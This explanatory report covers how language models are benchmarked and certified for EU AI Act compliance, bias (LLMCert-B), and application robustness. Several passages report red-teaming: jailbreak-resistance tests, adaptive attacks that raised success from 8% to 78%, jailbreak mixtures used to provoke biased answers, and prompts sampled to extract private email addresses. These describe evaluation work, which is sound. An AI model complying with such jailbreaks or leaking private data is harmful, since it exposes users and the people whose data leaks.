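In February 2025 MLCommons released version 1.1, which added French (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025). The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that qualified for testing but do not appear in the results, because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit them. Letting providers opt out may make the industry look better than it is, since a provider that expects a bad grade has a reason to stay out of the results.

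*The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that MLCommons had benchmarked 109 models across the AILuminate family by mid-2026. The main addition to the family is a test of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. MLCommons ran a draft of this test on 39 unnamed systems, and none did better under attack than on the ordinary safety test. MLCommons considers the judges' error rates in this draft too high for high-stakes decisions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a similar drop in frontier models that had earned "Good" or "Very Good" under normal use.

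A fixed set of prompts probably understates what a determined attacker can do. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary experiment in which the company PRISM Eval adapted its attacks to the target model, and the effectiveness of its prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

AILuminate may eventually lead to something like a certificate. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The programme is meant to offer developers official tests before release and turn the results into a "risk label" for buyers. MLCommons presents it as completing ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, which does not specify what a model must score. At the time of the announcement, the label was still a goal, and AILuminate produced grades rather than certificates. Under its terms, MLCommons supplies the benchmarks "as is", with no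 warranty.

Some of the rules for a certificate already exist. A company that advertises a grade must keep the model, its standing instructions and its safety features as they were in the test, and must present any changed system as untested. This is close to Snell's rule on helmet designs, and many software companies will find it uncomfortably strict. Independence would be harder to establish, because Google and Microsoft support the programme and also sell models that it would grade.

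### From a good score to legal compliance

A bank might build a loan-screening tool on a model with an overall COMPL-AI score of 0.84 and a "Very Good" from AILuminate. Credit scoring is a high-risk use under the Act, so the bank would have to manage the tool's risks, check its data for bias, keep technical documentation and records, and design the tool so that staff can oversee it. Both scores would be the same whether or not the bank did any of this.

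Even where a benchmark matches a duty, it has no pass mark. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot turn their scores into compliance verdicts until official standards define what is sufficient. They also state that COMPL-AI is not an official auditing tool and that its results are not legally binding. A court or regulator would therefore have no reason to treat a score of 0.84 as a pass or 0.72 as a fail.

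A low score does not prove a breach either, because Article 50(1) concerns the design of the whole system and the benchmark tests only one behaviour of the model. Yi-34B often failed to deny being human, but an application built on it might still comply by showing a clear notice at the top of every chat. Claude 3 Opus made no mistakes on the same benchmark, but an application built on it could still break the rule if it told only the customers who asked that they were talking to an AI.

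The scores can still be useful. A fairness score of 0.50 gives the bank a good reason to test the tool on its own loan applications before using it. Benchmark scores can also supply some of the evaluation results that developers of general-purpose models have to include in their technical documentation.

Guldimann and colleagues concluded that none of the models they examined fully complied with the Act, mainly because developers had published too little about their training and data. They could establish this lack of disclosure without running any benchmarks.

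### Asking models to judge the documents

Where compliance depends on documents, someone has to read them. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that this can take up to two and a half days and cost up to €7,500 for each AI system. Several research groups have tried using language models for this work. AIReg-Bench, which first appeared in October 2025, measures how closely the models' judgements match those of people with legal training.

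Companies rarely publish this kind of documentation, so Marino and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems with eight uses, including hiring, exam proctoring, emergency dispatch and credit scoring. Each excerpt concerns one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

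Six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers rated the excerpts. Three of them scored each excerpt for the probability that the system complied, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also rated the excerpts' realism, with a median of 4 out of 5. Ten language models then scored the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores.

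The main measure of agreement is a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The weighting counts a two-point difference four times as much as a one-point difference. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest agreement, 0.863, followed by GPT-5 with 0.849. Gemini's score was within one point of the human median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini had the lowest agreement, 0.624. These were 2025 models, so current ones may well do better.

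Some models were too lenient. On average, o3 mini scored excerpts 0.74 points above the human median, and GPT-4o scored them 0.46 points above it. o3 mini gave a higher score than the humans on 54.2% of the excerpts and a lower one on only 1.7%. Such an assessor is dangerous because nearly all its mistakes let a faulty system pass. Instructing GPT-4o to be harsh and critical made it less lenient, but its scores matched the experts' less well on every other measure. GPT-5 was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly stricter than the humans.

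The human ratings are a shaky standard for comparison. Agreement among the raters, measured on a different scale called Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one especially strict rater and one especially lenient one. Without those two, alpha rises to 0.786, but the researchers kept everyone's ratings rather than drop people after seeing the results.

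Taking the median also hides disputes. Three experts rated one excerpt about risk management in credit scoring 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that answered 1 would be four points off, even though one expert gave the same answer. High agreement with the median shows that a model can reproduce the majority view of a small panel, but a court might take a different view.

Real assessors can also go beyond the documents by examining source code and interviewing staff. If the documentation of a hiring system describes a recruiter who reviews every rejection, a model can judge whether that arrangement would satisfy the article on human oversight, but it cannot determine from the text whether the recruiter actually reviews them.

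## Statistical certificates for bias

In COMPL-AI, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.50 for fairness. Such a score describes a model's answers to a fixed list of questions, and it is hard to know how well it applies to other questions. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed an alternative, LLMCert-B, which puts a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a model answers without bias when prompts differ only in the demographic group they name.

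"Certificate" here means a mathematical guarantee, as it does in computer science. Unlike a certificate under ISO's definition, it doesn't need an independent body to vouch for it. Anyone who can send prompts to a model and read its answers can run LLMCert-B, even on a closed model such as GPT-4.

### How LLMCert-B works

The method has five steps:

1. The tester writes a set of prompts that are identical except for the group. One of the paper's sets asks the model to complete a sentence about a profession, once for a man and once for a woman. The group must be irrelevant to the request. A question about preparing to become a parent does not qualify, because a good answer may depend on who is asking.
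2. The tester defines a distribution of prompts, which is a rule for generating variations at random. In the paper, the rule puts the same piece of random text in front of every prompt in the set.
3. The tester draws *n* variations independently, and the model answers each prompt separately.
4. A judge compares the answers in each set and marks the set as biased or unbiased.
5. The tester counts the unbiased sets, *k*, and calculates a confidence interval.

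The unknown quantity is the probability *p* that the judge finds no bias in a randomly drawn set:

p = Pr[D(L(P₁), L(P₂)) = 0]

P₁ and P₂ are the matched prompts, L gives the model's answer to each, and D is the judge, which returns 0 for "unbiased" and 1 for "biased".

The interval comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For a given *p*, the chance of exactly *i* unbiased sets out of *n* is

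P(i) = C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. The lower bound is the value of *p* at which a result of *k* or better would have only a 2.5% chance. The upper bound is the value at which a result of *k* or worse would have only a 2.5% chance:

P(k) + P(k + 1) + … + P(n) = 0.025 gives the lower bound

P(0) + P(1) + … + P(k) = 0.025 gives the upper bound

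If every set is unbiased, the upper bound is 1. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value at least 95% of the time.

For the employer whose assistant drafts references, the tester draws 50 requests at random and has the assistant write each reference once for Daniel and once for Fatima. The judge finds 47 of the 50 pairs unbiased, or 94%, but the confidence interval runs from 83% to 99%. If 940 of 1,000 pairs were unbiased, also 94%, the interval would run from about 92% to 95%. An employer who requires at least 90% could rely only on the larger test.

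### Results for nine models

Chaudhary and colleagues tested for gender bias with 250 sentences about professions and for racial bias with 48 stereotypes. They computed separate certificates for every sentence, using 50 samples per certificate at 95% confidence.

They used three kinds of added text. The first was a string of random tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The second was a random mixture of known jailbreaks. The third was a jailbreak with numerical noise added to the model's internal representation of it, which is possible only with open models. The nine models date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since released newer ones. These are the average results for gender bias in five of them:

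| Model | Unbiased, no added text | Unbiased, one fixed jailbreak | Bounds, random text | Bounds, mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 93–100% | 92–100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |

The other four models (two Llama 2 and two Vicuna) had average lower bounds of at least 90% in both of the last two columns. Larger models were not consistently fairer than smaller ones.

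GPT-4's row gives the best reason for sampling from a distribution. A conventional test with the fixed jailbreak would have suggested that GPT-4 was immune to it, but random variations of it produced biased answers often enough to reduce the lower bound to 80%.

The top result in the table, 93–100%, is the best possible. Even if all 50 samples are unbiased, the lower bound is only 93%, so the certificate cannot rule out bias in 7% of cases. The results in the table are averages over 250 certificates, each covering variations on a single sentence. At 95% confidence, as many as a dozen of the 250 intervals could be expected to miss the true value.

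### How many trials a low failure rate takes

A 7% failure rate would be far too high for many uses. To support a stronger claim, the tester needs more trials. Suppose that *n* independent trials produce no failure. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

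The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 clean trials, the tester can claim a failure rate below 1%. A claim of "below 1 in 10,000" takes about 30,000. (LLMCert-B's bound for a clean run is nearer 3.7/n, because its interval reserves half of the 5% for the other end.)

A single failure raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n:

| Failures | Upper bound after 300 trials | Trials needed for "below 1%" | Trials needed for "below 1 in 10,000" |
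|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 299 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 | about 47,000 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 | about 63,000 |
| 5 | 3.5% | about 1,050 | about 105,000 |

A tester has to fix the number of trials and the permitted number of failures in advance. A tester who sees one failure in 300 trials cannot keep adding trials until the bound falls below 1%, because continuing long enough would let some models with failure rates above 1% pass.

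A test that allows no failures often rejects good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the allowed rate, has only a 55% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure (0.998³⁰⁰). A test of 1,050 trials that allows five failures supports the same claim, and that model would pass it about 98% of the time.

Bounds from small samples are very loose. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses the same method to certify rules for when a model should answer a question and when it should decline. For Google's small Gemma 2 2B model, no errors in 41 cases gave an upper bound of 7% on the error rate, and no errors in 22 cases gave 13%. For one type of error, the upper bound had to stay within a limit of 50%. A rule with 6 errors in 22 cases passed with a bound of 47%, while a rule with 8 errors failed with 56%.

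The more familiar margin of error, based on the normal distribution, is unreliable in such cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that it shrinks to zero when a model gets everything right, even on a short test. They find the Clopper–Pearson interval wider than necessary and recommend other methods, but the more cautious interval seems sensible for a certificate.

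They also warn that related questions do not count as independent trials. If the employer's tester takes 30 requests and rewords each one ten times, the 300 results are weaker evidence than results from 300 separate requests would be, because a model that mishandles one version will probably mishandle the others.

Computing time is a minor obstacle. LLMCert-B needs one to two minutes for 50 samples, so 30,000 would take 10 to 20 hours at the same speed. Human judges would take much longer, 500 hours at a minute per pair.

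### Whose prompts?

A bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. Mistral 7B never gave a biased pair of answers about professions when no text was added to the prompts, but with mixed jailbreaks its bounds were 22–42%. Its developer could truthfully publish the first result, and a critic could truthfully publish the second. Neither result would help the employer much, because managers will request references with ordinary prompts about real colleagues. Chaudhary and colleagues advise developers to build the distribution from prompts common in their own application.

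*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) raises a related problem with tests that use controversial statements. Models often reject the statement or note that bias may exist, and existing tests can count these responses as biased. The paper instead offers a set of realistic, open-ended questions that people have checked.

Small changes in the distribution can greatly affect the results. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a programming language for writing such certificates and use it to test models that interpret images of roads. They asked Qwen2-VL whether a right turn was possible when the way was clear. The bounds on its accuracy were 78–88% in simulated sunshine and 3–10% in heavy rain. A certificate based on the sunny images would have been valid for those conditions, but it would not have shown how poorly the model performed in heavy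 rain.

The bounds also describe average behaviour. A failure rate below 1% may be good enough for staff who type normal requests, but an attacker will look for prompts that cause failures.

### Mistakes by the judge

For gender bias, LLMCert-B's judge is a small language model that rates how favourably a text describes someone. Chaudhary and colleagues compared its verdicts on 490 pairs of answers with those of three paid annotators per pair. The judge matched the majority verdict on 76% of the pairs. When it flagged bias, the annotators agreed 93% of the time, but it found only half of the pairs that they considered biased.

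*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the 3/n rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. It also recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Bias tests need the same check. If a judge misses half of all biased pairs and passes all 300 pairs in a test, the tester can claim a rate below 1% only for bias that the judge detects. The bound on all bias is about 2%, and testing more pairs does not reduce the share of biased pairs that the judge misses.

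Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect judge would have produced lower bounds. They also argue that combining many samples often smooths out the judge's mistakes. That is true of random mistakes that cancel out, but this judge's mistakes are mostly in one direction.

The judge for racial bias is cruder. It looks for phrases of agreement or disagreement, and flags a set only if the model agrees with a stereotype about one group but not about the other. A model that endorsed the same insult about black people and white people would pass. A model that refused to answer would also pass, so an assistant that refused to write any references would get a perfect certificate. Refusals account for some of the good results of GPT-4, Claude and Llama.

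A judge can also mistake ordinary inconsistency for bias. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested the model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical questions. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they reworded one sentence but kept the gender the same. The difference was not statistically significant.

Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every swap with a harmless rewording of similar length. When they reanalysed a medical dataset that had seemed to show sensitivity to gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. Their method still detected a clear gender bias when models had to guess people's occupations from short biographies.

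The employer could borrow the idea by having the assistant write two references for Daniel from slightly different requests. If the two references differ as much as Daniel's and Fatima's do, the assistant is erratic rather than sexist or racist, which is still a fault but needs a different remedy.

### Fairness depends on the use

Even with the right prompts and a perfect judge, LLMCert-B covers only one meaning of fairness, which is that changing the group should not change the answer. Suppose a hiring tool ignores names and sex but prefers applicants without gaps in their employment. Swapping "Daniel" for "Fatima" would not change its answer, so the tool would do very well. But if more of the women had taken time off to raise children, it might still recommend 40% of the men and 25% of the women. Whether that is unfair depends on whether a career gap is a legitimate reason to reject someone,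 and collecting more samples cannot answer that question.

Experts do not agree on a definition either. Freiberger and Buchmann (2024), in *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, interviewed 14 of them, 12 from industry and two with a background in academia. Five described fairness in roughly LLMCert-B's sense, four favoured versions of equal outcomes for comparable members of different groups, and six emphasised that everyone should be able to use the system. Some held more than one view. One expert pointed out that making a recruitment system more inclusive can conflict with treating each applicant identically.

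Nine of the 14 said that fairness depends on how a model is used. One compared hiring with medicine. In hiring, a certifier might check that a model represents men and women similarly. In medicine, differences between the sexes can help doctors choose a better treatment, so the certifier should check whether the treatment works for each sex. A medical model that always gave men and women the same advice could do well on a careless swap test and still harm patients. Someone who knows the field therefore has to decide which prompts belong in the test before anyone calculates a bound.

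Freiberger and Buchmann sorted what the experts wanted a certifier to examine into six main criteria with 18 sub-criteria. The six are the certification process, governance, project planning, data, modelling and evaluation, and operations. A result from LLMCert-B would be evidence mainly for one sub-criterion, evaluation. A certifier could not use it to determine whether the training data represented the people affected, whether users can report unfair answers, or whether the company repeats its fairness tests after an update.

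Some experts wanted separate certificates for a general-purpose model and for the version a company adapts to its own task, because the adaptation can change how fair the model is. One wanted the result to show how far a system meets each concept of fairness, instead of a pass or fail. The study lists what to examine, but Freiberger and Buchmann did not design or test a certification procedure, and they interviewed nobody from the public sector.

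### Proofs for smaller networks

For some smaller neural networks, researchers can prove that a property holds for every input in a region. Suppose a very simple network scores loan applications as 3*x* − 2*y* + 1 and approves any score above zero. If *x* and *y* both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the lowest possible score is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 + 1 = 1. The network therefore approves all of the infinitely many possible applications in that region.

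Real networks have many layers, so software has to carry the range of possible values through each one. The calculated range tends to grow wider than the true one. If it includes a wrong answer, the proof is inconclusive, and the software can split the region into smaller pieces and try again. Li's *Certified Trustworthiness in the Era of Large Language Models* gives a typical guarantee from this field, a minimum accuracy that holds against any sufficiently small change to the input.

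Large language models are much harder to certify. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, the existing methods need access to a model's internals, which developers of closed models don't provide, and lose too much precision on large models to reach a conclusion. There are also too many inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power of 10,000 possible prompts of 2,000 tokens. Proving that a model is never biased is almost certainly impossible, because some prompt will always draw out a biased answer. LLMCert-B therefore estimates how often biased answers occur.

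Chaudhary and colleagues combined the two approaches in a small experiment. They used Lumos to sample prompts designed to extract private email addresses. For each prompt, a program called Beaver calculated firm limits on the probability of a leak without sampling answers. From 50 sampled prompts per test, they concluded with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small open model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information.

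Guarantees against a deliberate attacker require far more computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies that a system will still recognise a harmful prompt after an attacker makes limited changes to it. Certifying each prompt took a million random samples, and 50 prompts took eight high-end processors about two weeks. Each guarantee covers one prompt, at 99% confidence.

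## Two proposals to certify applications

A bias certificate covers one property, and someone who knows the field still has to choose the prompts. Pasfield (2025), in *Powering LLM Regulation through Data*, proposes a certification scheme built around such experts, with a separate test for each use of a model. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, propose a more formal scheme, which they tried on an application that checks the security of cloud systems.

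### The case for certifying each use

Wesley Pasfield, of the US Census Bureau, begins by comparing AI applications with human professionals. A therapist needs a licence, and the way to get one is well known, but a company that wants to sell an AI mental health coach has no established way to show that the coach is as competent as a licensed professional.

When he wrote, lawmakers had mostly sorted models by the computing power used to train them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025, set a computing threshold, as did SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The EU's AI Act uses one to identify general-purpose models that could cause systemic harm.

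Pasfield argues that fixed thresholds soon go out of date, because better data and training methods get more out of the same computing power. He also thinks that rules aimed at the developers of large models favour the richest companies, which can afford the financial risk. His main objection is that regulators learn little from a threshold about the product a consumer uses, which also depends on its instructions, data and any further training. He compares this to a drug regulator evaluating the ingredients but never the drug. California's governor raised a related concern in his veto message, warning that a law covering only the most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", since small specialised ones may be just as dangerous.

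General benchmarks have a similar problem. A model with a high average score will probably do well at a particular job, but the score is a weaker predictor the less the job resembles the benchmark's questions. Pasfield accepts public votes on which chatbot gives the better answer as a guide, but only for low-risk products. Models have passed the American bar and medical licensing exams, but he had not seen anyone propose using those exams to certify models.

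This is a good argument about consumer protection, but a weaker one against thresholds in general. SB 1047 was meant to prevent catastrophes, and testing a mental health coach would not reveal whether the underlying model could help to cause one. Pasfield suggests that regulators could also use thresholds, if they keep adjusting them, to decide which developers have to register their models and disclose information about them.

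### Pasfield's test, step by step

Suppose a company wants a certificate for a dietary coach. Under Pasfield's workflow, with invented details:

1. Experts write prompts that users of such a product might type, such as "I take warfarin. Should I stop eating spinach?"
2. They write a reference answer to each prompt. Here, it would advise the user to keep her intake of leafy greens steady and to ask her clinic before changing her diet. They also write a marking guide, which may use a simple right or wrong or a scale.
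3. The certifier sets a pass mark, perhaps with several tiers.
4. It publishes some of the prompts and answers so that companies know what to expect, and keeps the rest hidden for the test. It keeps renewing the hidden part so that the questions do not end up in a model's training data.
5. Experts mark the first submissions by hand. Later, a model judge takes over most of the marking, using the reference answers, and people continue to audit it.

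A company that passes can display the certificate, and it must make clear to users that the product runs on a language model.

Starting with human markers is sensible, because their marks can later be used to measure how often the model judge is wrong. The hidden questions are harder to protect than they appear in the workflow. The certifier has to send them to the product to run the test, and a company that hosts its own product can read them in its logs. A company that fails and applies again should get new questions.

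Pasfield doesn't specify a pass mark, but he wants products to perform acceptably compared with certified human experts. The certifier could therefore give the hidden questions to licensed dietitians and base the pass mark on their results.

He concedes that creating and maintaining the datasets will take a lot of labour, and suggests synthetic data as one way to reduce it. As a rough guide, supporting a claim that fewer than 1% of answers are wrong takes about 300 questions answered without a failure. If an expert needs ten minutes to write each question and its reference answer, and five minutes to mark a reply, the dataset takes 50 hours and each submission another 25. That is manageable for one use, even with a second expert checking the first, but the certifier would have to repeat the work for every use and keep replacing old questions.

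Pasfield also accepts that nobody can certify every use. He would prioritize those that most benefit society, starting from a White House list of uses that affect people's safety or rights, such as medical diagnosis and detecting student plagiarism. A product that is both a mental health coach and a dietary coach could need two certificates. The scheme therefore suits narrow products much better than a general-purpose chatbot, which would need a certificate for each of its many uses.

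Pasfield doesn't say who should run the scheme, and he leaves the certifier to define when an updated product needs a new test. He also reports no trial of the workflow, so its costs and reliability are unknown.

### Five gaps in current assessment

Pasfield's experts judge a product by its answers. Bena and colleagues think that a certifier should also look at how the developer built it. They are mainly interested in "non-functional" properties, which concern how well a system behaves rather than what task it performs. Security, robustness and fairness are examples. They find five gaps in the way people currently assess such properties:

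- **Transparency.** Developers of closed models reveal little about their training. Even when the training data is public, there is too much of it to check.
- **Neglected properties.** Most tests measure accuracy and performance, although laws increasingly require evidence of safety and security.
- **Unclear definitions.** "Robustness" can mean that a model copes with typing errors, that it resists jailbreaks, or that the code it writes keeps working once installed.
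- **Unreliable methods.** Scoring by reference answers or by a model judge is error-prone, and even the order of the options can sway a judge.
- **Missing stages.** Most tests examine only the output. Yet adding a few safe examples to the data used for further training can make a model much safer, so the training is relevant evidence.

To cover the missing stages, Bena and colleagues collect evidence in four "dimensions". Pre-training is the model's initial training on a large body of text. Adaptation fits the model to a task, through further training or through instructions and examples in the prompt. Inference is when the model receives a prompt and responds. The last, which they call the artifact, is the output and its effect on whatever uses it.

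How these apply depends on the type of application:

| Type | What happens to the output | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | A person reads it | A chatbot | Pre-training, adaptation and inference together, output |
| Artifact generation | Another program uses it | A tool that writes configuration files | All four dimensions separately |
| Decision-making | The application acts on it | A tool that selects security checks | Pre-training, adaptation and inference together, output |

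Standalone and decision-making applications combine adaptation with inference because they adapt the model through the prompt, at the moment of use.

### A map of acceptable behaviour

A conventional test compares each result with an expected one, which is difficult when a model can solve a problem in several acceptable ways. Bena and colleagues therefore have the certification authority map every behaviour that is compatible with the property, along with the checks that would confirm each one.

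The map is a directed hypergraph. An arrow in a hypergraph can connect a group of points to another group, whereas an arrow in an ordinary directed graph connects only one point to another. A single arrow can therefore express a rule such as "checks A and B must both succeed before check C". Two arrows from the same point represent alternatives.

Each point on the map is either a check or a verdict. A check specifies what to examine and how. A "guard" attached to the check determines which arrow to follow next, based on the check's result. The arrows eventually lead to a verdict for each dimension and then to an overall verdict. An application earns a certificate if the evidence supports at least one complete path.

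The paper's example is an application that writes deployment files, which specify how a computer system should run a service, including how many copies to start. The developer has adapted the model using files from public repositories and wants a certificate for robustness.

For adaptation, the laboratory first inspects where the training files came from. Depending on the answer, it then looks for evidence that the developer added varied versions of the files or trained on easy examples before hard ones. For inference, it asks the application for a file for a service that must stay available even if part of the system fails. The application could start several copies of the service and route traffic between them, or use a load balancer that adds and removes copies as demand changes. Both solutions are acceptable, but they need different checks.

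### From initialisation to certificate

An accredited laboratory carries out the process on the authority's behalf. It has six steps:

1. **Initialisation.** The laboratory starts with the authority's map and no evidence for any check.
2. **Source selection.** It chooses a starting check, which is one that does not depend on any other. In the example, it could begin with the request for a highly available service.
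3. **Evidence collection.** It runs the check, records the result and follows the arrow that the guard selects. The application's file starts 11 copies of the service without a load balancer, so the next check is whether the file can route traffic to them. It can. Further checks find that the system will test the health of the service every ten seconds and always restart it after a failure. The laboratory then returns to the remaining starting checks. An attempted jailbreak fails, which counts in the application's favour, but a check of the response time ends in an error.
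4. **Pruning.** The laboratory removes the response-time check because it produced no evidence. It also removes the load balancer check, which it never needed to run, and any arrows that depended on either.
5. **Aggregation.** It looks for a complete path through what is left. If there is none, the application fails. Here, one path remains.
6. **Award.** The authority signs a certificate that contains the original map and the evidence collected.

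If the laboratory repeated the process, the application might write a file with a load balancer instead. The laboratory would then follow the other branch, and the application could still pass. A conventional test that expected one particular solution would reject the other. Including the map in the certificate also lets a buyer see exactly which checks the authority required.

The drawback is that the authority has to think of every acceptable behaviour in advance. If the application kept the service available in a sound way that was not on the map, it could not be certified. Bena and colleagues acknowledge that drawing the map by hand is a significant burden that limits the scheme's use in practice. They plan to develop templates and partly automate the work.

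The example's map allows an overall verdict based either on evidence about pre-training and adaptation, or on evidence about adaptation, inference and output. Surprisingly, under the first option, an authority could certify an application as robust because its developer trained it well, even if nobody had examined any file it wrote. The authority could avoid this by making the output checks compulsory.

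### Does the order of the options matter?

Bena and colleagues tested their scheme on the three parts of their cloud security application. One part receives a list of available security checks, or "probes", and recommends the most relevant ones to run. Since the order of the list should not affect the recommendation, they tried to certify this part for "resilience to order bias".

They had GPT-4.1 write 100 probes for cloud systems, such as one that finds unencrypted storage, and corrected them by hand. For each trial, they drew 10 to 100 probes at random and listed them in two different random orders. The model had to choose the best 3, 6, 10 or 15 from each list. They instructed it in the prompt not to let the order affect its judgement.

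The measure of bias is the share of the selection that changes:

bias = 1 − |A₁ ∩ A₂| ÷ m

A₁ and A₂ are the two selections, |A₁ ∩ A₂| is the number of probes in both, and *m* is the number of probes the model had to choose each time. If it chose three probes each time and two were in both selections, the bias would be 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33. The bias ranges from 0 for identical selections to 1 for selections with no probes in common.

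Most prompts also contained a worked example about a different subject, machine learning. The example answer was either the first two probes on its list, the last two, or two chosen at random. Using the first two might encourage the model to favour the top of the list. A fourth version of the prompt had no example.

The four models date from 2024 and 2025. The last row does not come from the paper. It is the average score for choosing probes at random, calculated for the same list lengths and selection sizes:

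| Model | Average bias | Lists of 10 or 25 | Lists of 50 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.524 | 0.298 | 0.637 |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 0.640 | 0.393 | 0.764 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.661 | 0.362 | 0.810 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 0.761 | 0.586 | 0.848 |
| *Random choice* | *0.793* | *0.623* | *0.877* |

The smallest model was the least biased. The misleading examples made little difference. They had no effect on Gemma and raised DeepSeek-R1's average from 0.735 to 0.786, a small increase compared with the variation between trials.

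Bena and colleagues observe that bias rises with the length of the list and falls as the model selects more probes. Random choice would produce the same pattern. Two random selections of *m* probes from a list of *n* share, on average, a fraction *m*/*n* of their probes, so their expected bias is 1 − *m*/*n*. Choosing 3 from 100 gives 0.97, and choosing 6 from 10 gives 0.40. The scores should therefore be compared with chance. DeepSeek-R1 did barely better than chance, while Gemma did clearly better.

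The formula also does not separate the effect of order from ordinary inconsistency. The experiment did not include two runs with the list in the same order, which would have been a control like the one Yang and colleagues recommend for bias tests. There may also be no single correct selection. All 100 probes were suitable for cloud systems, and the prompt described the scenario simply as "cloud", so a model could reasonably choose different probes each time. The scores show that the recommendations are unstable, which is a good reason not to rely on them, but order may be only part of the cause.

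### When one good answer is enough

Another part of the application explains the results of the security checks to non-experts. Bena and colleagues tested the readability of these explanations with two standard formulas, one based on the length of words and sentences and the other on the number of unfamiliar words. They collected the results of a successful and an unsuccessful run of ten probes and asked the model, gpt-oss-20b, to explain each result five times. The test required at least one of the five explanations to be readable by a student in the last year of high school.

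The application failed with all four versions of the prompt. Its sentences were simple enough, but it used too many unfamiliar words. The failure at least shows that the scheme can refuse a certificate. But neither formula checks whether an explanation is correct, so a clear but completely wrong explanation would have passed.

The third part of the application writes deployment files. The property tested was security, which required a file to contain three protective settings, including one that prevents the program from running with administrator privileges. Two models each wrote ten files for each of four versions of the prompt. All of Qwen3-Coder's files contained the three settings. Code Llama, an older model, produced four secure files with one version of the prompt, one with another, and none with the other two.

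The assessment required only one secure file, so four out of ten and one out of ten both passed. Bena and colleagues point out that developers often generate several answers and use the best. The rule makes sense for an application that does this and automatically rejects insecure files. An application whose files are secure only 10% of the time would pass a ten-file test of this kind 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If it were certified as secure without that safeguard, a customer who generated one file would have a 90% chance of getting an insecure one.

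Even Qwen3-Coder's perfect result, ten secure files out of ten, is limited evidence. Under the method used for bias certificates, it supports only the claim that at least 69% of files written from that prompt are secure. A security certificate should require a minimum rate of secure files and enough files to establish that rate.

### Secret training and the choice of pass mark

The scheme is supposed to improve on an ordinary output test mainly by covering the whole development of an application. However, Bena and colleagues allow the authority to leave out pre-training and adaptation if the developer keeps them secret, or to assess them from whatever documents are available. For an application built on a closed model, the certifier may then have only the output as evidence, as in the tests that Bena and colleagues criticise.

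Two applications could therefore hold certificates for "robustness" after very different examinations. A buyer who read the maps carefully could discover this, but one who searched only for the label would not. The exemption may also discourage developers from disclosing their training data, because disclosure gives the laboratory more to find fault with and refusal lets them skip those checks.

The paper's experiments don't show how well the scheme handles training, because none of them examined pre-training. The test of recommendations used evidence on adaptation and inference, and the other two tests used only the output. Bena and colleagues list a process for partial assessment as future work. At a minimum, the certificate should state on its front page which stages the laboratory did not examine. Getting access to those stages is a separate problem that a certifier can't solve without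 legal powers.

The pass mark is the other weak point. For order bias, the authority sets a maximum, and the application gets its certificate if it scores below that. The paper does not recommend a value. Mistral Large, which scored 0.640, would fail with a maximum of 0.6 and pass with 0.7. In this scheme, a maximum of zero means that there is no requirement, although it looks like the strictest setting.

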